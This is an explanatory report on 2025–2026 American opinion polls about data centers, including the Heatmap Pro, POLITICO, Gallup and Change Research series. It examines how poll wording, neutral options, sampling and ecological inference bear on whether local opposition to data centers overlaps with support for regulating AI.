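# Polls on data centers and their overlap with support for AI regulation

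## What the polls ask and what an overlap would look like

A data center is a building full of computers that store data, run online services, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Between 2025 and late 2026, Americans went from evenly split over having one near their homes to heavily opposed, and large majorities also told pollsters that they wanted more regulation of AI. People may oppose data centers because they dislike AI, but that explanation needs evidence that the same people oppose data centers and want more AI regulation, and pollsters seldom publish the figures that would show this.

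### Why pollsters started asking

The United States has more than 4,000 data centers, many of them in Virginia, Texas and California, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*. For decades they mostly served the internet and cloud computing, but AI has changed both their number and their size. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the amount of computation used to train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) grows about fivefold a year. The chips must exchange data quickly, so builders pack them close together. A standard rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and the heat requires large cooling systems, some of which evaporate water. Epoch AI estimates that one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas,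 needs as much electricity as Seattle uses, more land than 450 soccer fields, and $32 billion for construction and equipment.

Five large technology companies raised their capital spending above $400 billion in 2025, mainly to build data centers, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected a further 75% rise in 2026. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from data centers grew 17% that year, while total electricity demand worldwide grew 3%. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers' demand will double by 2030 but still make up only about 3% of the global total. However, this demand is concentrated on particular grids, where people living nearby notice it.

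Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, was polled about them early. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports that 69% of the state's voters were comfortable with a new data center in their community in 2023, compared with 35% in March 2026. Elsewhere there was little public opinion to measure. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* describes earlier opinion, "where it existed", as largely welcoming. Developers had assumed that they could build without public support, according to the university's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). In 2025, however, opponents or other obstacles blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch that Halper and colleagues cite. Data Center Watch also counted nearly 400 local opposition groups,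 twice as many as a year before.

National pollsters began asking about data centers after the fights over them had started. Pew asked its first questions in January 2026, when a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers. Gallup asked its first in March. By early November, the analyst Alex Lundry had counted 145 polls on the subject that year (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026).

### Three questions that reports run together

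The simplest polls ask whether people would accept a data center nearby. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of adults opposed one in their local area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. Below, "local opposition" means this opposition to a data center in one's own area. It doesn't necessarily mean opposition to AI. People may oppose a nearby data center because they worry about a well or an electricity bill, even if they don't object to AI or use it all day.

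A question about a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new data centers, differs from one about a local data center because a moratorium applies to everyone's neighborhood at once. Answers to the two questions can differ even within one sample. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed it, for net support (support minus opposition) of +4 points. Yet 49% of the same respondents supported a moratorium and 16% opposed one. Another 27% chose "neither support nor oppose" on the moratorium. Offering that option lowers both of the other figures, which makes them hard to compare with results from a poll without it.

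Support for a moratorium also depends on the alternatives a question offers. In a DHM poll reported by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), 66% of Oregon voters supported temporarily blocking construction of AI data centers. When a national Morning Consult poll in July 2026 offered "clear rules" with transparency, community input and protection against higher bills as the alternative, 57% chose the rules and only 23% chose a moratorium. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released that result under a heading about voters choosing guardrails. The samples differ, so wording cannot explain the whole gap, but a voter could consistently support the Oregon proposal and still prefer the rules in the national poll.

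AI regulation means legal rules on how companies develop or use AI, not rules on where data centers can be built. A pause goes further and halts the development of more advanced AI. Pollsters sometimes ask people to choose between the two. CNBC's October 2026 poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), contrasted a pause with letting companies continue while Congress works on regulations. Someone who picks the second option may want strict regulation but not want development to stop in the meantime.

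Politicians have deliberately linked data centers to AI regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban new construction until Congress enacts law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), gives slower AI development as one aim of the bill. Maine's legislators passed a measure in April 2026 to block large new data centers until the fall of 2027, whether or not any AI law is enacted. Poll respondents who support "a moratorium" could support either kind, and the percentage in favor does not show their reasons.

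### How to read the surveys

Pollsters publish a topline, which gives the overall result for each question, and often crosstabs, which split the answers to one question by the answers to another or by group. A percentage in the topline may cover only some of the respondents. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 8,512 adults, but it asked about data centers' effect on home energy costs only if they had heard at least a little about data centers. Of the 6,715 who had, the topline shows that 50% called the effect mostly bad, which is 38% of all adults.

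To learn how many people hold two views at once, a reader needs a crosstab of those two questions, or the raw data. Published crosstabs tend to divide respondents in other ways. The 2023 Washington Post-Schar School poll in Virginia divides voters by sex, region, party, ideology, age, race, education, income and whether they have children under 18. Its crosstabs show how Democrats or Northern Virginians answered, but not how people who were uneasy about a data center answered other questions.

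The margin of error allows for chance in who gets sampled. Pew's was 1.4 points at the 95% level, so about 95 in 100 samples drawn the same way would land within 1.4 points of the result for all adults. For a simple random sample, the formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is 3.1 points. Smaller groups have wider margins. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) lists margins of 1.8 points for all 5,511 respondents, 5.5 for the 554 Black adults and 8.5 for the 230 Asian adults.

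Polls also have errors that do not come from chance. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 election polls with the results and put the real uncertainty at roughly twice the stated margin, because pollsters miss some kinds of people and others do not reply. Polls on AI regulation usually have no election result to check against.

A poll's accuracy also depends on how the pollster found the respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws addresses or phone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. People in an opt-in online panel sign themselves up, often for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind in 2021 on 28 facts known from government data, such as smoking and voter turnout. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels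 and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Much of the difference appeared to come from people who click through without reading. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a probability sample the same question, 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

Careless respondents make overlap especially hard to measure. In the 2021 opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. If someone like that clicks "support" for both a moratorium and AI regulation, they are counted as holding both views even though they probably don't hold either.

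News organizations, universities and polling organizations pay for some of the surveys on data centers, and groups with a position pay for others. According to a CNN guide carried by the Colorado station KRDO, missing details about a poll's sponsor are a first reason to doubt it. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), whose memo recommends data centers that run on wind and solar power. Such sponsorship does not make the numbers false, but a sponsor can influence which questions the pollster asks, which alternatives respondents see and which result gets the headline, so the wording of the questions deserves a closer look than the press release.

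### What two majorities allow

If 60% of people oppose a local data center and 70% want more AI regulation, the people who hold both views could still be a minority.

If 60% of people oppose the data center and 70% want AI regulation, then between 30% and 60% hold both views. The overlap is 30% if everyone who does not oppose the data center wants regulation, and 60% if every opponent wants it. If the two views are unrelated, the overlap is 60% of 70%, or 42%.

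The table below takes an overlap of 48%. All its figures are invented.

| Invented example, % of all respondents | Want more AI regulation | Do not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oppose a local data center | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Do not oppose one | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Among opponents, 48 out of 60 want regulation, which is 80%. Among everyone else (supporters, but also people who took a neutral option or had no opinion) it is 22 out of 40, or 55%. Opposing a data center therefore makes a person more likely than others to want AI regulated, and this is what "association" means, as distinct from the overlap. A common measure of it for a table of this kind is the correlation called phi:

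phi = (48 × 18 − 12 × 22) / √(60 × 40 × 70 × 30) ≈ 0.27

Phi is 0 when two views are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. With these totals it cannot go above 0.80, since some people must want regulation without opposing the building. A phi of 0.27 is therefore a real but modest link. The overlap is 48%, but it would be 42% even if the two views were unrelated. Chance would not easily produce the 25-point gap between 80% and 55%, because the gap's margin of error is about 6 points in a simple random sample of 1,000 people.

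The Oregon poll provides a real example, though its question was about a moratorium rather than local opposition. In that poll, 66% supported blocking construction, and 89% wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models. Even without a crosstab, at least 55% of voters must have supported both. The overlap could be anywhere from 55% to 66%, and it would be 59% if the two views were unrelated, so these totals don't show whether the association is positive or negative. A safety rule that nearly everyone wants will have support in nearly every group, including people who would be glad to have a data center.

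### Groups, individuals and causes

We have no crosstab of the two opinions, and a link between them across parties may not hold across individuals. Even if Democrats are both more opposed to data centers and more supportive of AI regulation than Republicans, the people who oppose data centers may not be more likely to support regulation.

Another invented case has two parties of equal size. In one, 80% oppose a local data center and 90% want more AI regulation; in the other, the figures are 40% and 50%. The overall figures are 60% and 70%, as before. The share holding both views could be as low as 70% in the first party and zero in the second, or 35% overall. Then only 58% of data center opponents would want more regulation, compared with 88% of everyone else. The party with more opposition to data centers would still have more support for regulation, even though individual opponents were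 less likely than other people to support it. Such an extreme arrangement is unlikely, but the party figures alone cannot rule it out.

Sociologists have known about this problem since 1950, when Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* demonstrated it with data from the 1930 US census. Foreign-born individuals were somewhat more likely than native-born ones to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but states with a higher percentage of foreign-born people tended to have a lower percentage of illiterate people (a correlation of −0.526). Robinson's explanation is the arithmetic above. Group percentages come from a table's row and column totals, which do not determine the cells inside it. The same caution applies to comparisons between regions and over time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that local opposition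 rose 12 points while views on AI regulation held steady, but those results don't show how many people both opposed local data centers and supported AI regulation at either date.

Even if people who oppose data centers also tend to support AI regulation, that association would not show which view causes the other. Distrust of AI might turn people against data centers, or a fight over a local project might lead them to read about AI and want it regulated. Both views might also grow out of something else, such as party loyalty or a dislike of large technology companies. Pew's January survey has a similar ambiguity on a smaller scale. In that survey, 67% of adults who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The news might have put people off, or people who were already worried might have followed the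 news.

A split-sample experiment can measure how mentioning AI affects people's answers. For example, the pollster could ask a randomly chosen half of respondents about a "data center" and the other half about an "AI data center". Any difference in the answers beyond chance would then be due to the wording. The experiment would not show whether years of distrusting AI had led someone to oppose a data center, because pollsters cannot randomly assign that distrust.

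## The Heatmap Pro tracking poll: a year of falling support

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate and energy news site Heatmap, has asked American voters the same question about data centers four times since August 2025. Voters first read that data centers "house the servers that power the internet, apps, and artificial intelligence", then answer the question "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" Because the wording has stayed the same, it cannot explain changes in the answers.

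### Four waves of one question

In the first wave, 44% of voters supported a nearby data center and 42% opposed it. By February 2026, Heatmap found that 28% supported one and 52% opposed it. Opposition kept rising in the next two waves.

| Heatmap Pro wave | Sample | Opposed | Change since previous wave |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| August 2025 | national sample of voters | 42% | |
| February 2026 | 2,091 registered voters | 52% | +10 |
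| May 15–28, 2026 | 4,118 registered voters | about 71% | +19 |
| August 8–13, 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | +4 |

Heatmap's February article dates the first wave to the fall of 2025, but Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* dates it to August. For the May and August waves, the polling firm Embold Research texted voters, who responded on the web.

More than half of the rise came between February and May. The summer rise was much smaller, at 4 points, but it is probably more than chance. The margins of error were 1.6 points in May and 2.3 in August, so the margin on the difference is about 2.8 points. Strong opposition also grew, from 55% of voters in May to more than 60% in August, while strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*.

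The early part of the decline looks different from the later part. Between August and February, support fell by 16 points but opposition rose by only 10, because the share of voters on neither side grew from 14% to 20%. Some people may have stopped supporting data centers before they began to oppose them. The polls cannot confirm this because each one surveyed a different sample, so they show how the totals changed but not which people changed their views.

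Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's founding executive editor, put net support in August at −43 points among Republicans, −65 among independents and −75 among Democrats, NationofChange reported. These average about −61. If the national figure is close to that, about one voter in seven still supported a data center nearby.

By August, net support among rural voters was −63, close to the figure for all voters. In February, net support had been −20 among rural Republicans and −8 among Republicans in cities and suburbs. That 12-point gap may have been partly due to chance. If about 250 of the 2,091 voters polled were rural Republicans, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 13 points.

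Heatmap emphasizes electricity bills most in explaining the decline. In August 2025 and again in May 2026, it listed about a dozen possible causes of rising power prices and asked voters how much they blamed each one. The share who blamed new data centers "a lot" rose from 28% to more than half, which moved data centers from near the bottom of the list to the top. That share roughly doubled in every party. In May, it was 62% among Democrats, 45% among Republicans who do not identify with Donald Trump's MAGA movement and 40% among those who do. It was 67% among people aged 18 to 34, who were also the age group most opposed to data centers, and 44% among those over 65.

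Prices were already rising before the AI boom. Heatmap cites a 21% increase in the two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Data centers have since added to prices in some areas. People may have turned against data centers because they blamed them for higher prices, or the blame may have followed from their opposition.

In the May wave, nearly half of voters were also pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, and Heatmap presents this as one cause of the opposition to data centers. The totals are consistent with that but don't establish it. If 71% oppose a nearby data center and 48% are pessimistic about AI, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 19% to 48%, and it would be 34% if the two views were unrelated. Voters who are pessimistic about AI also don't necessarily want it regulated.

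### Support for a moratorium

In the same wave, a majority of voters supported a nationwide halt to new data center construction. Democrats supported it by 66% to 19%, independents by 58% to 21% and Republicans by 55% to 28%. Voters were about as likely to support a moratorium in their own state as a national one. Support was higher among women and younger people, and almost 10 points higher among rural voters than among urban and suburban voters.

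The idea came from the political left, but most Republicans in the sample accepted it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to slowing AI down.

Support for a national moratorium was also lower than opposition to a nearby data center. No party's support exceeded 66%, so at least 5% of voters opposed a nearby data center without supporting the moratorium, and the real share could be much larger. Heatmap reported only support and opposition, with no option for the "clear rules" that most voters in the Morning Consult poll preferred to a moratorium.

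Governors have been more cautious than these voters. Janet Mills of Maine, a Democrat, vetoed the moratorium her state's legislature passed. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, instead issued an executive order in July that paused state environmental permits for up to a year. Local governments have gone further, and Heatmap Pro counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centers. Candidates could gain from supporting restrictions. *July 2026 POLITICO Poll results on data centers, taxes and candidate scandals* (Wiederkehr, 2026) reports that nearly half of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for someone who proposed a moratorium in their state.

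### The POLITICO Poll's three-mile question

The news organization POLITICO and the London polling company Public First began their own poll series in January 2026. They survey all adults, not only registered voters, about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported the first results, from 2,093 adults who answered online between January 16 and 19. Support was 37% and opposition 28%, while 36% neither supported nor opposed the idea.

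Opposition then rose to 41% in July, and support fell to 24%. In October, opposition reached 50%, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). This 22-point rise in nine months is close to the 23 points Heatmap recorded between February and August, although POLITICO's figures are much lower throughout.

In January, about a quarter of respondents either did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong, and 15% picked answers such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games. Among people open to a local data center, 48% said they would oppose one that added $25 a month to their energy bills. These answers suggest that support would fall fast if people came to believe data centers were raising their bills, and Heatmap's figures suggest that this belief spread over the spring.

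The July poll showed an uneven change. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports the rise in opposition among Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters, and BTW Media reports the fall in support.

| POLITICO Poll, data center within three miles | Support, January | Oppose, January | Support, July | Oppose, July | Change in net support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
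| Harris voters | 36% | 33% | 22% | 53% | −34 |
| Trump voters | 45% | 26% | 34% | 33% | −18 |

Opposition rose by 20 points among Harris voters and by 7 among Trump voters. Support also fell among Trump voters, but the share on neither side grew from 29% to 33%. Among Harris voters, that share shrank from 31% to 25%.

### Whether the issue has become partisan

Heatmap's August wave and POLITICO's July poll found partisan gaps of the same size, although the articles about them seem to reach opposite conclusions. Net support was 32 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in Heatmap's poll, and 32 points higher among Trump voters than among Harris voters in POLITICO's. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as increasingly polarized, while Meyer, writing about the Heatmap wave, stressed that support had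 shifted across parties, ages, incomes, and urban and rural areas.

The polls differ on how much Republicans support data centers. POLITICO found Trump voters almost evenly divided, with net support of +1, while Heatmap found Republicans heavily opposed, with net support of −43. Based on POLITICO's result, a Republican candidate could expect to lose some supporters by opposing a data center, but based on Heatmap's, the candidate could expect to please most of the party.

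The two polls may also differ on whether the gap is new. In POLITICO's series, it doubled in six months, from 16 points of net support to 32. Heatmap's February article gives net figures only for the two groups of Republicans, so net support among all Republicans must have been between −8 and −20 then. It fell by 23 to 35 points over the next six months, more than the 18-point drop among POLITICO's Trump voters.

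A third series suggests that the parties were already divided by the end of 2025. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in December, 56% of Republican-leaning voters and 33% of Democratic-leaning voters supported building data centers across the country. By April, support had fallen to 47–52% among Republicans and 23–24% among Democrats, depending on the wording, and the gap between them was about the same or slightly wider.

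A breakdown of Trump voters helps explain the starting point in POLITICO's series, which looks odd beside this. Viral Trends Report's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026), a copy of a POLITICO article, puts January support at 55% among Trump voters who call themselves MAGA Republicans, 38% among other Trump voters and 36% among Harris voters. Outside the MAGA group, then, support hardly differed by party to begin with.

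Americans have since come to see the parties more differently on data centers. POLITICO reported in October that nearly half of Americans saw Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38% in January, and that 44% saw Democrats as the party that would stop them. Campaign advertising probably contributed. Democrats ran almost 80% of the 579 ads that mentioned data centers in competitive races, and virtually every ad was negative. Even so, supporting a data center would hurt candidates of both parties, making 41% of voters less likely to vote for a Republican and 39% less likely to vote for a Democrat. Opposing one would help Democrats more, with 47% of voters more likely to support a Democrat who did so, compared with 36% for a Republican.

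Data centers had become a partisan issue in that Democrats were more opposed to them than Republicans were and Democratic candidates gained more from the issue. But majorities of the two parties were not on opposite sides, as they are on an issue like abortion.

### Why polls from the same months give different levels

Two polls conducted in the second week of August 2026 found very different levels of opposition to data centers. Heatmap found 75% opposed. Public First, which also runs the POLITICO Poll, surveyed 2,007 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports 46% opposed and 26% in support.

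The largest reason is the share of people on neither side, which depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a neutral option. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and only 2% of its respondents chose none of them. A rough correction is to leave out everyone on neither side and calculate opposition among the rest.

| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure | Opposed, among those who took a side |
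|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POLITICO, January | 28% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Heatmap, February | 52% | 28% | 20% | 65% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Change Research, April (own community) | 65% | 25–26% | 9–10% | 72% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 60% | 24% | 16% | 71% |
| POLITICO, July | 41% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |

The spring polls agree closely on this measure. Gallup asked adults about a data center "to support artificial intelligence", Change Research asked registered voters, and The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens about a data center in their community without mentioning AI. Their headline figures range from 60% to 71%, but among people who took a side they range from 71% to 72%.

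The calculation assumes that people in the middle would split like everyone else if pressed, which may be wrong. It also leaves much of the gap between the polls unexplained. In August, 64% of ITIF's respondents who took a side were opposed. The equivalent figure for Heatmap must be at least 75%, and would be about 84% if support was near one in seven. A neutral option can't explain the Milltown Partners result either, because supporters (38%) outnumbered opponents in that poll.

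Polling registered voters instead of all adults makes only a small difference. In POLITICO's July poll, opposition averaged 43% across Harris and Trump voters, against 41% for all adults, so leaving out people who did not vote would raise the figure by only a couple of points. The method of contact might matter more. People who answer a text message about politics may have stronger opinions than people who regularly fill in online surveys, but nobody has tested this for data centers by running both methods side by side.

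Wording probably had its largest effect in the winter, when many people had not yet formed a view. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports a survey of 5,428 people by the progressive firm Blue Rose Research, conducted from January 30 to February 3. In it, 52% would not support data centers near areas where people live, and another 8% would not support one in their own community. Only 16% supported building near homes, including their own. Less than two weeks before the survey began, POLITICO had found more support than opposition. Blue Rose asked about building near where people live, while POLITICO asked about a three-mile radius, which in a city could include several other neighborhoods.

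By late summer the results were closer together. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that in a poll for The Economist from August 28 to 31, 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good, little changed from 48% and 22% three months before. A poll by Decision Desk and SurveyMonkey found that 69% opposed data centers near their homes, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Pew's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported in September that many people are still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

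Differences between such results over time are not evidence of a trend. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from November 23, gives a figure 18 points below Heatmap's August result, but that does not mean opposition declined in the fall. POLITICO asked the same question each time and got its highest figure in October.

### How near is "near", and does it matter if the question mentions AI?

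Change Research measured the effect of distance by asking the same voters about data centers across the United States, in their local area, and on property near their homes. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points.

| Change Research, share opposed | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Across the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
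| In the local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| On property near home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

In April, opposition was 8 or 9 points higher for data centers near people's homes than for those in the local area, and 12 points higher for the local area than for the country. These differences are large enough to explain much of the remaining gap between a poll that asks about data centers "near where you live" and one that asks about those within three miles. But people also object to data centers that wouldn't be near them. Opposition to data centers anywhere in the country rose by 39 points in 13 months, more than opposition to one near home, which had less room to rise.

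Opposition also rose earlier in Change Research's polling than in Heatmap's. Change Research found 64% opposed to a data center near home in December 2025, two months before Heatmap found 52%. The two series are connected, since Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's poll, is Change Research's nonpartisan research arm. Their results were close again by spring, when Change Research found 73–74% opposed in April and Heatmap found about 71% in May. The winter disagreement is a reason not to attribute Heatmap's 19-point jump to any particular event between February and May.

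The April survey tested whether mentioning AI changed people's answers about data centers. One version of the question gave AI as an example of what data centers power. The other left AI out and mentioned only the storage and processing of data. Among people who read the version with AI, 55% opposed building data centers across the country, compared with 51% of those who read the other. If half the sample saw each version, the margin of error on that 4-point gap is about 4 points, so the effect is small and might be zero. The two versions gave almost identical results for the local area and for property near home.

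In POLITICO's January poll, 49% of Harris voters favored building more data centers in the United States, but only 28% did when the question described the construction as a push by Trump to develop AI models. That wording introduced Trump and AI together. Trump's name was probably responsible for most of the drop, since Change Research found so little movement from AI alone.

Change Research's wording test does not show that opponents of data centers are indifferent to AI, because its two versions would also produce the same local result if voters had AI in mind whichever one they read. By April 2026, many voters may have thought of AI as soon as they read the words "data center". Earlier questions in a survey can also bring AI to mind. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May and June, respondents answered seven numbered questions about AI just before the two on data centers. One of the seven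 asked whether they agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence.

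## The Gallup and Harvard polls: data centers beside nuclear plants, factories and warehouses

Many people object to any large project near their homes, so local opposition to a data center does not show whether they object to data centers in particular. Two polls allow a comparison because they asked the same respondents about other facilities too. In November 2025, Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, asked about a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse. Opposition to the data center fell between opposition to the car factory and opposition to the petrochemical plant. In March 2026, Gallup asked about a data center and a nuclear power plant, and respondents were much more opposed to the data center.

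### Four facilities on one scale

Ansolabehere asked 1,000 people from the online panel of the polling company YouGov whether they would support or oppose each facility in their area. Scores ran from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, with .5 for a neutral answer, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Warehouses for online shopping averaged .61, car factories .57, data centers .51 and petrochemical plants .37.

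Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* gives some of the percentages behind these scores. About 40% supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed it, compared with 23% and 52% for a petrochemical plant. The scores also reflect how strongly people felt. If milder support counted as .75 and milder opposition as .25, the data center's net support of +8 would give a score of .52 with equal shares of strong supporters and strong opponents. The actual score of .51 suggests that strong opponents were slightly more common. For the petrochemical plant, the same arithmetic suggests that strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about 23 percentage points.

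The margin of error was 3 points for the percentages and would be roughly .02 for each score. The .06 gap between the data center and the car factory is therefore probably not due to chance.

Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. The data center's middling score is consistent with that, but it doesn't rule out a separate objection to AI. The warehouse, another very large building that serves an online business, scored .10 higher. Respondents might have rated the data center lower because of its electricity use, pollution or connection with AI. The poll asked how they expected a facility to affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life, but AI was not on that list.

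### Electricity prices and quality of life

Majorities expected both harms and benefits from a data center. Sixty-six percent thought it would raise electricity prices and 8% thought it would lower them, while 58% expected more pollution and 8% expected less. But nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. Pew Research Center found similarly mixed views in January. Americans were more negative than positive about data centers' effects on the environment, energy costs and nearby quality of life, but more positive than negative about their economic effects.

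People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. Some or all of this gap may come from other expectations, since someone who expects lower bills may also expect cleaner air and a more pleasant town. Ansolabehere tried to separate these effects with a regression, which estimates how much support differs between people who disagree about prices but agree about everything else in the analysis. Once the analysis included pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the estimated link between prices and support fell by about half, which would leave roughly 18 points.

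An invented example with only one other belief shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of people who expect lower prices also expect a data center to make their community a better place to live, compared with 25% of those who expect higher prices.

| Invented example, % who support a local data center | Expect lower prices | Expect higher prices | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expect a better community | 70 | 52 | 18 |
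| Expect a worse community | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Everyone | 58 | 22 | 36 |

Among people with the same expectations for the community, expectations about prices make an 18-point difference to support. The overall gap is twice as large because people who expect lower prices are also more likely to expect a better community, and in this example that second expectation makes a 40-point difference.

Quality of life also mattered most in the real data. Axios describes it as twice as important as electricity prices, but the Salata Institute describes it as nearly three times as important as any other factor. Ansolabehere found that the remaining factors mattered about equally, and was surprised that jobs and growth mattered as much as prices.

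This result explains less than it seems to. "Quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and the look of a place, so it overlaps with several of the other factors. It is also close to an overall judgment of the data center. Someone who thinks a data center would make their community a worse place to live has almost said that they oppose it, so a strong statistical link between the two answers is unsurprising.

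The regression may also understate the importance of electricity prices. If people expect higher bills to make life in their community worse, then comparing only people who agree about quality of life leaves out part of the effect of the bills. That effect could be somewhere between 18 points and the 36-point gap.

The sample is also small for this kind of analysis. Only 8% of respondents, about 80 people, expected lower prices. If the 36-point gap is between them and everyone who expected higher prices, its margin of error would be about 12 points even with a simple random sample, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

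Even a larger sample would not show whether the beliefs or the opinion came first. Someone who already dislikes the idea of a data center may be more likely to agree that one would raise bills and pollute the air.

### More opposition than to a nuclear plant

Gallup modeled its data center question on one it first asked in 2001, about whether people would favor or oppose a nuclear plant near them to help meet the country's need for electricity. The new question replaces the nuclear plant with a data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S.," so the answers can be compared. According to the topline from Gallup (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,000 randomly selected adults, asked everyone both questions and varied which came first. The margin of error was 4 points.

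In the poll, 71% of respondents opposed the data center and 53% opposed the nuclear plant. For the data center, 48% were strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favor, compared with 34% and 18% for the nuclear plant. The margin of error on the 18-point gap in total opposition would be at most about 7 points, even if few of the same people opposed both.

News reports also stressed that opposition to the data center was higher than Gallup had ever recorded for a nuclear plant, which was 63% in 2001 and 2005. However, Gallup asked the nuclear question only in 2001, from 2004 to 2007, and in 2026. It has no figure from the years just after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, when opposition might have been higher.

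Bonifield (2026), in *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition*, took the result to mean that Americans would prefer to live near a nuclear plant. Gallup did not ask anyone to choose between the two, but its totals imply that between 24% and 53% of adults opposed both, and between 18% and 47% opposed only the data center. A general dislike of building anything nearby cannot explain why people opposed only the data center.

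Adding "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose" in Gallup's crosstabs shows where the gap between the two facilities comes from.

| Gallup, March 2026 | Oppose a data center | Oppose a nuclear plant | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | 71% | 53% | 18 |
| Men | 68% | 38% | 30 |
| Women | 76% | 67% | 9 |
| Aged 18–34 | 74% | 47% | 27 |
| Aged 35–54 | 73% | 49% | 24 |
| Aged 55 and over | 69% | 59% | 10 |
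| Republicans | 63% | 43% | 20 |
| Independents | 74% | 54% | 20 |
| Democrats | 75% | 57% | 18 |

The 18-point gap is about the same size in each party but much larger among men than among women, mainly because men are far more accepting of nuclear plants. Younger adults are also more accepting of nuclear plants than older adults, but no more accepting of data centers. The gap partly reflects a recent change in opinion about nuclear power. It would be 8 points if current views on data centers were compared with views on nuclear plants in 2005. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear energy, the highest share so far and 7 points more than in 2021.

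The parties differed more in strong opposition than in total opposition. Among Democrats, 56% strongly opposed a data center, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Change Research's April poll of registered voters found a wider party gap in total local opposition, with 73–76% of Democrats and 53–55% of Republicans opposed.

Opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. If each region made up a fifth to a quarter of the sample, the margin of error on the difference between the Midwest and the West would be about 11 points, so only the widest regional gaps are likely to be real. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition between cities, suburbs and rural areas, or by race, education or income.

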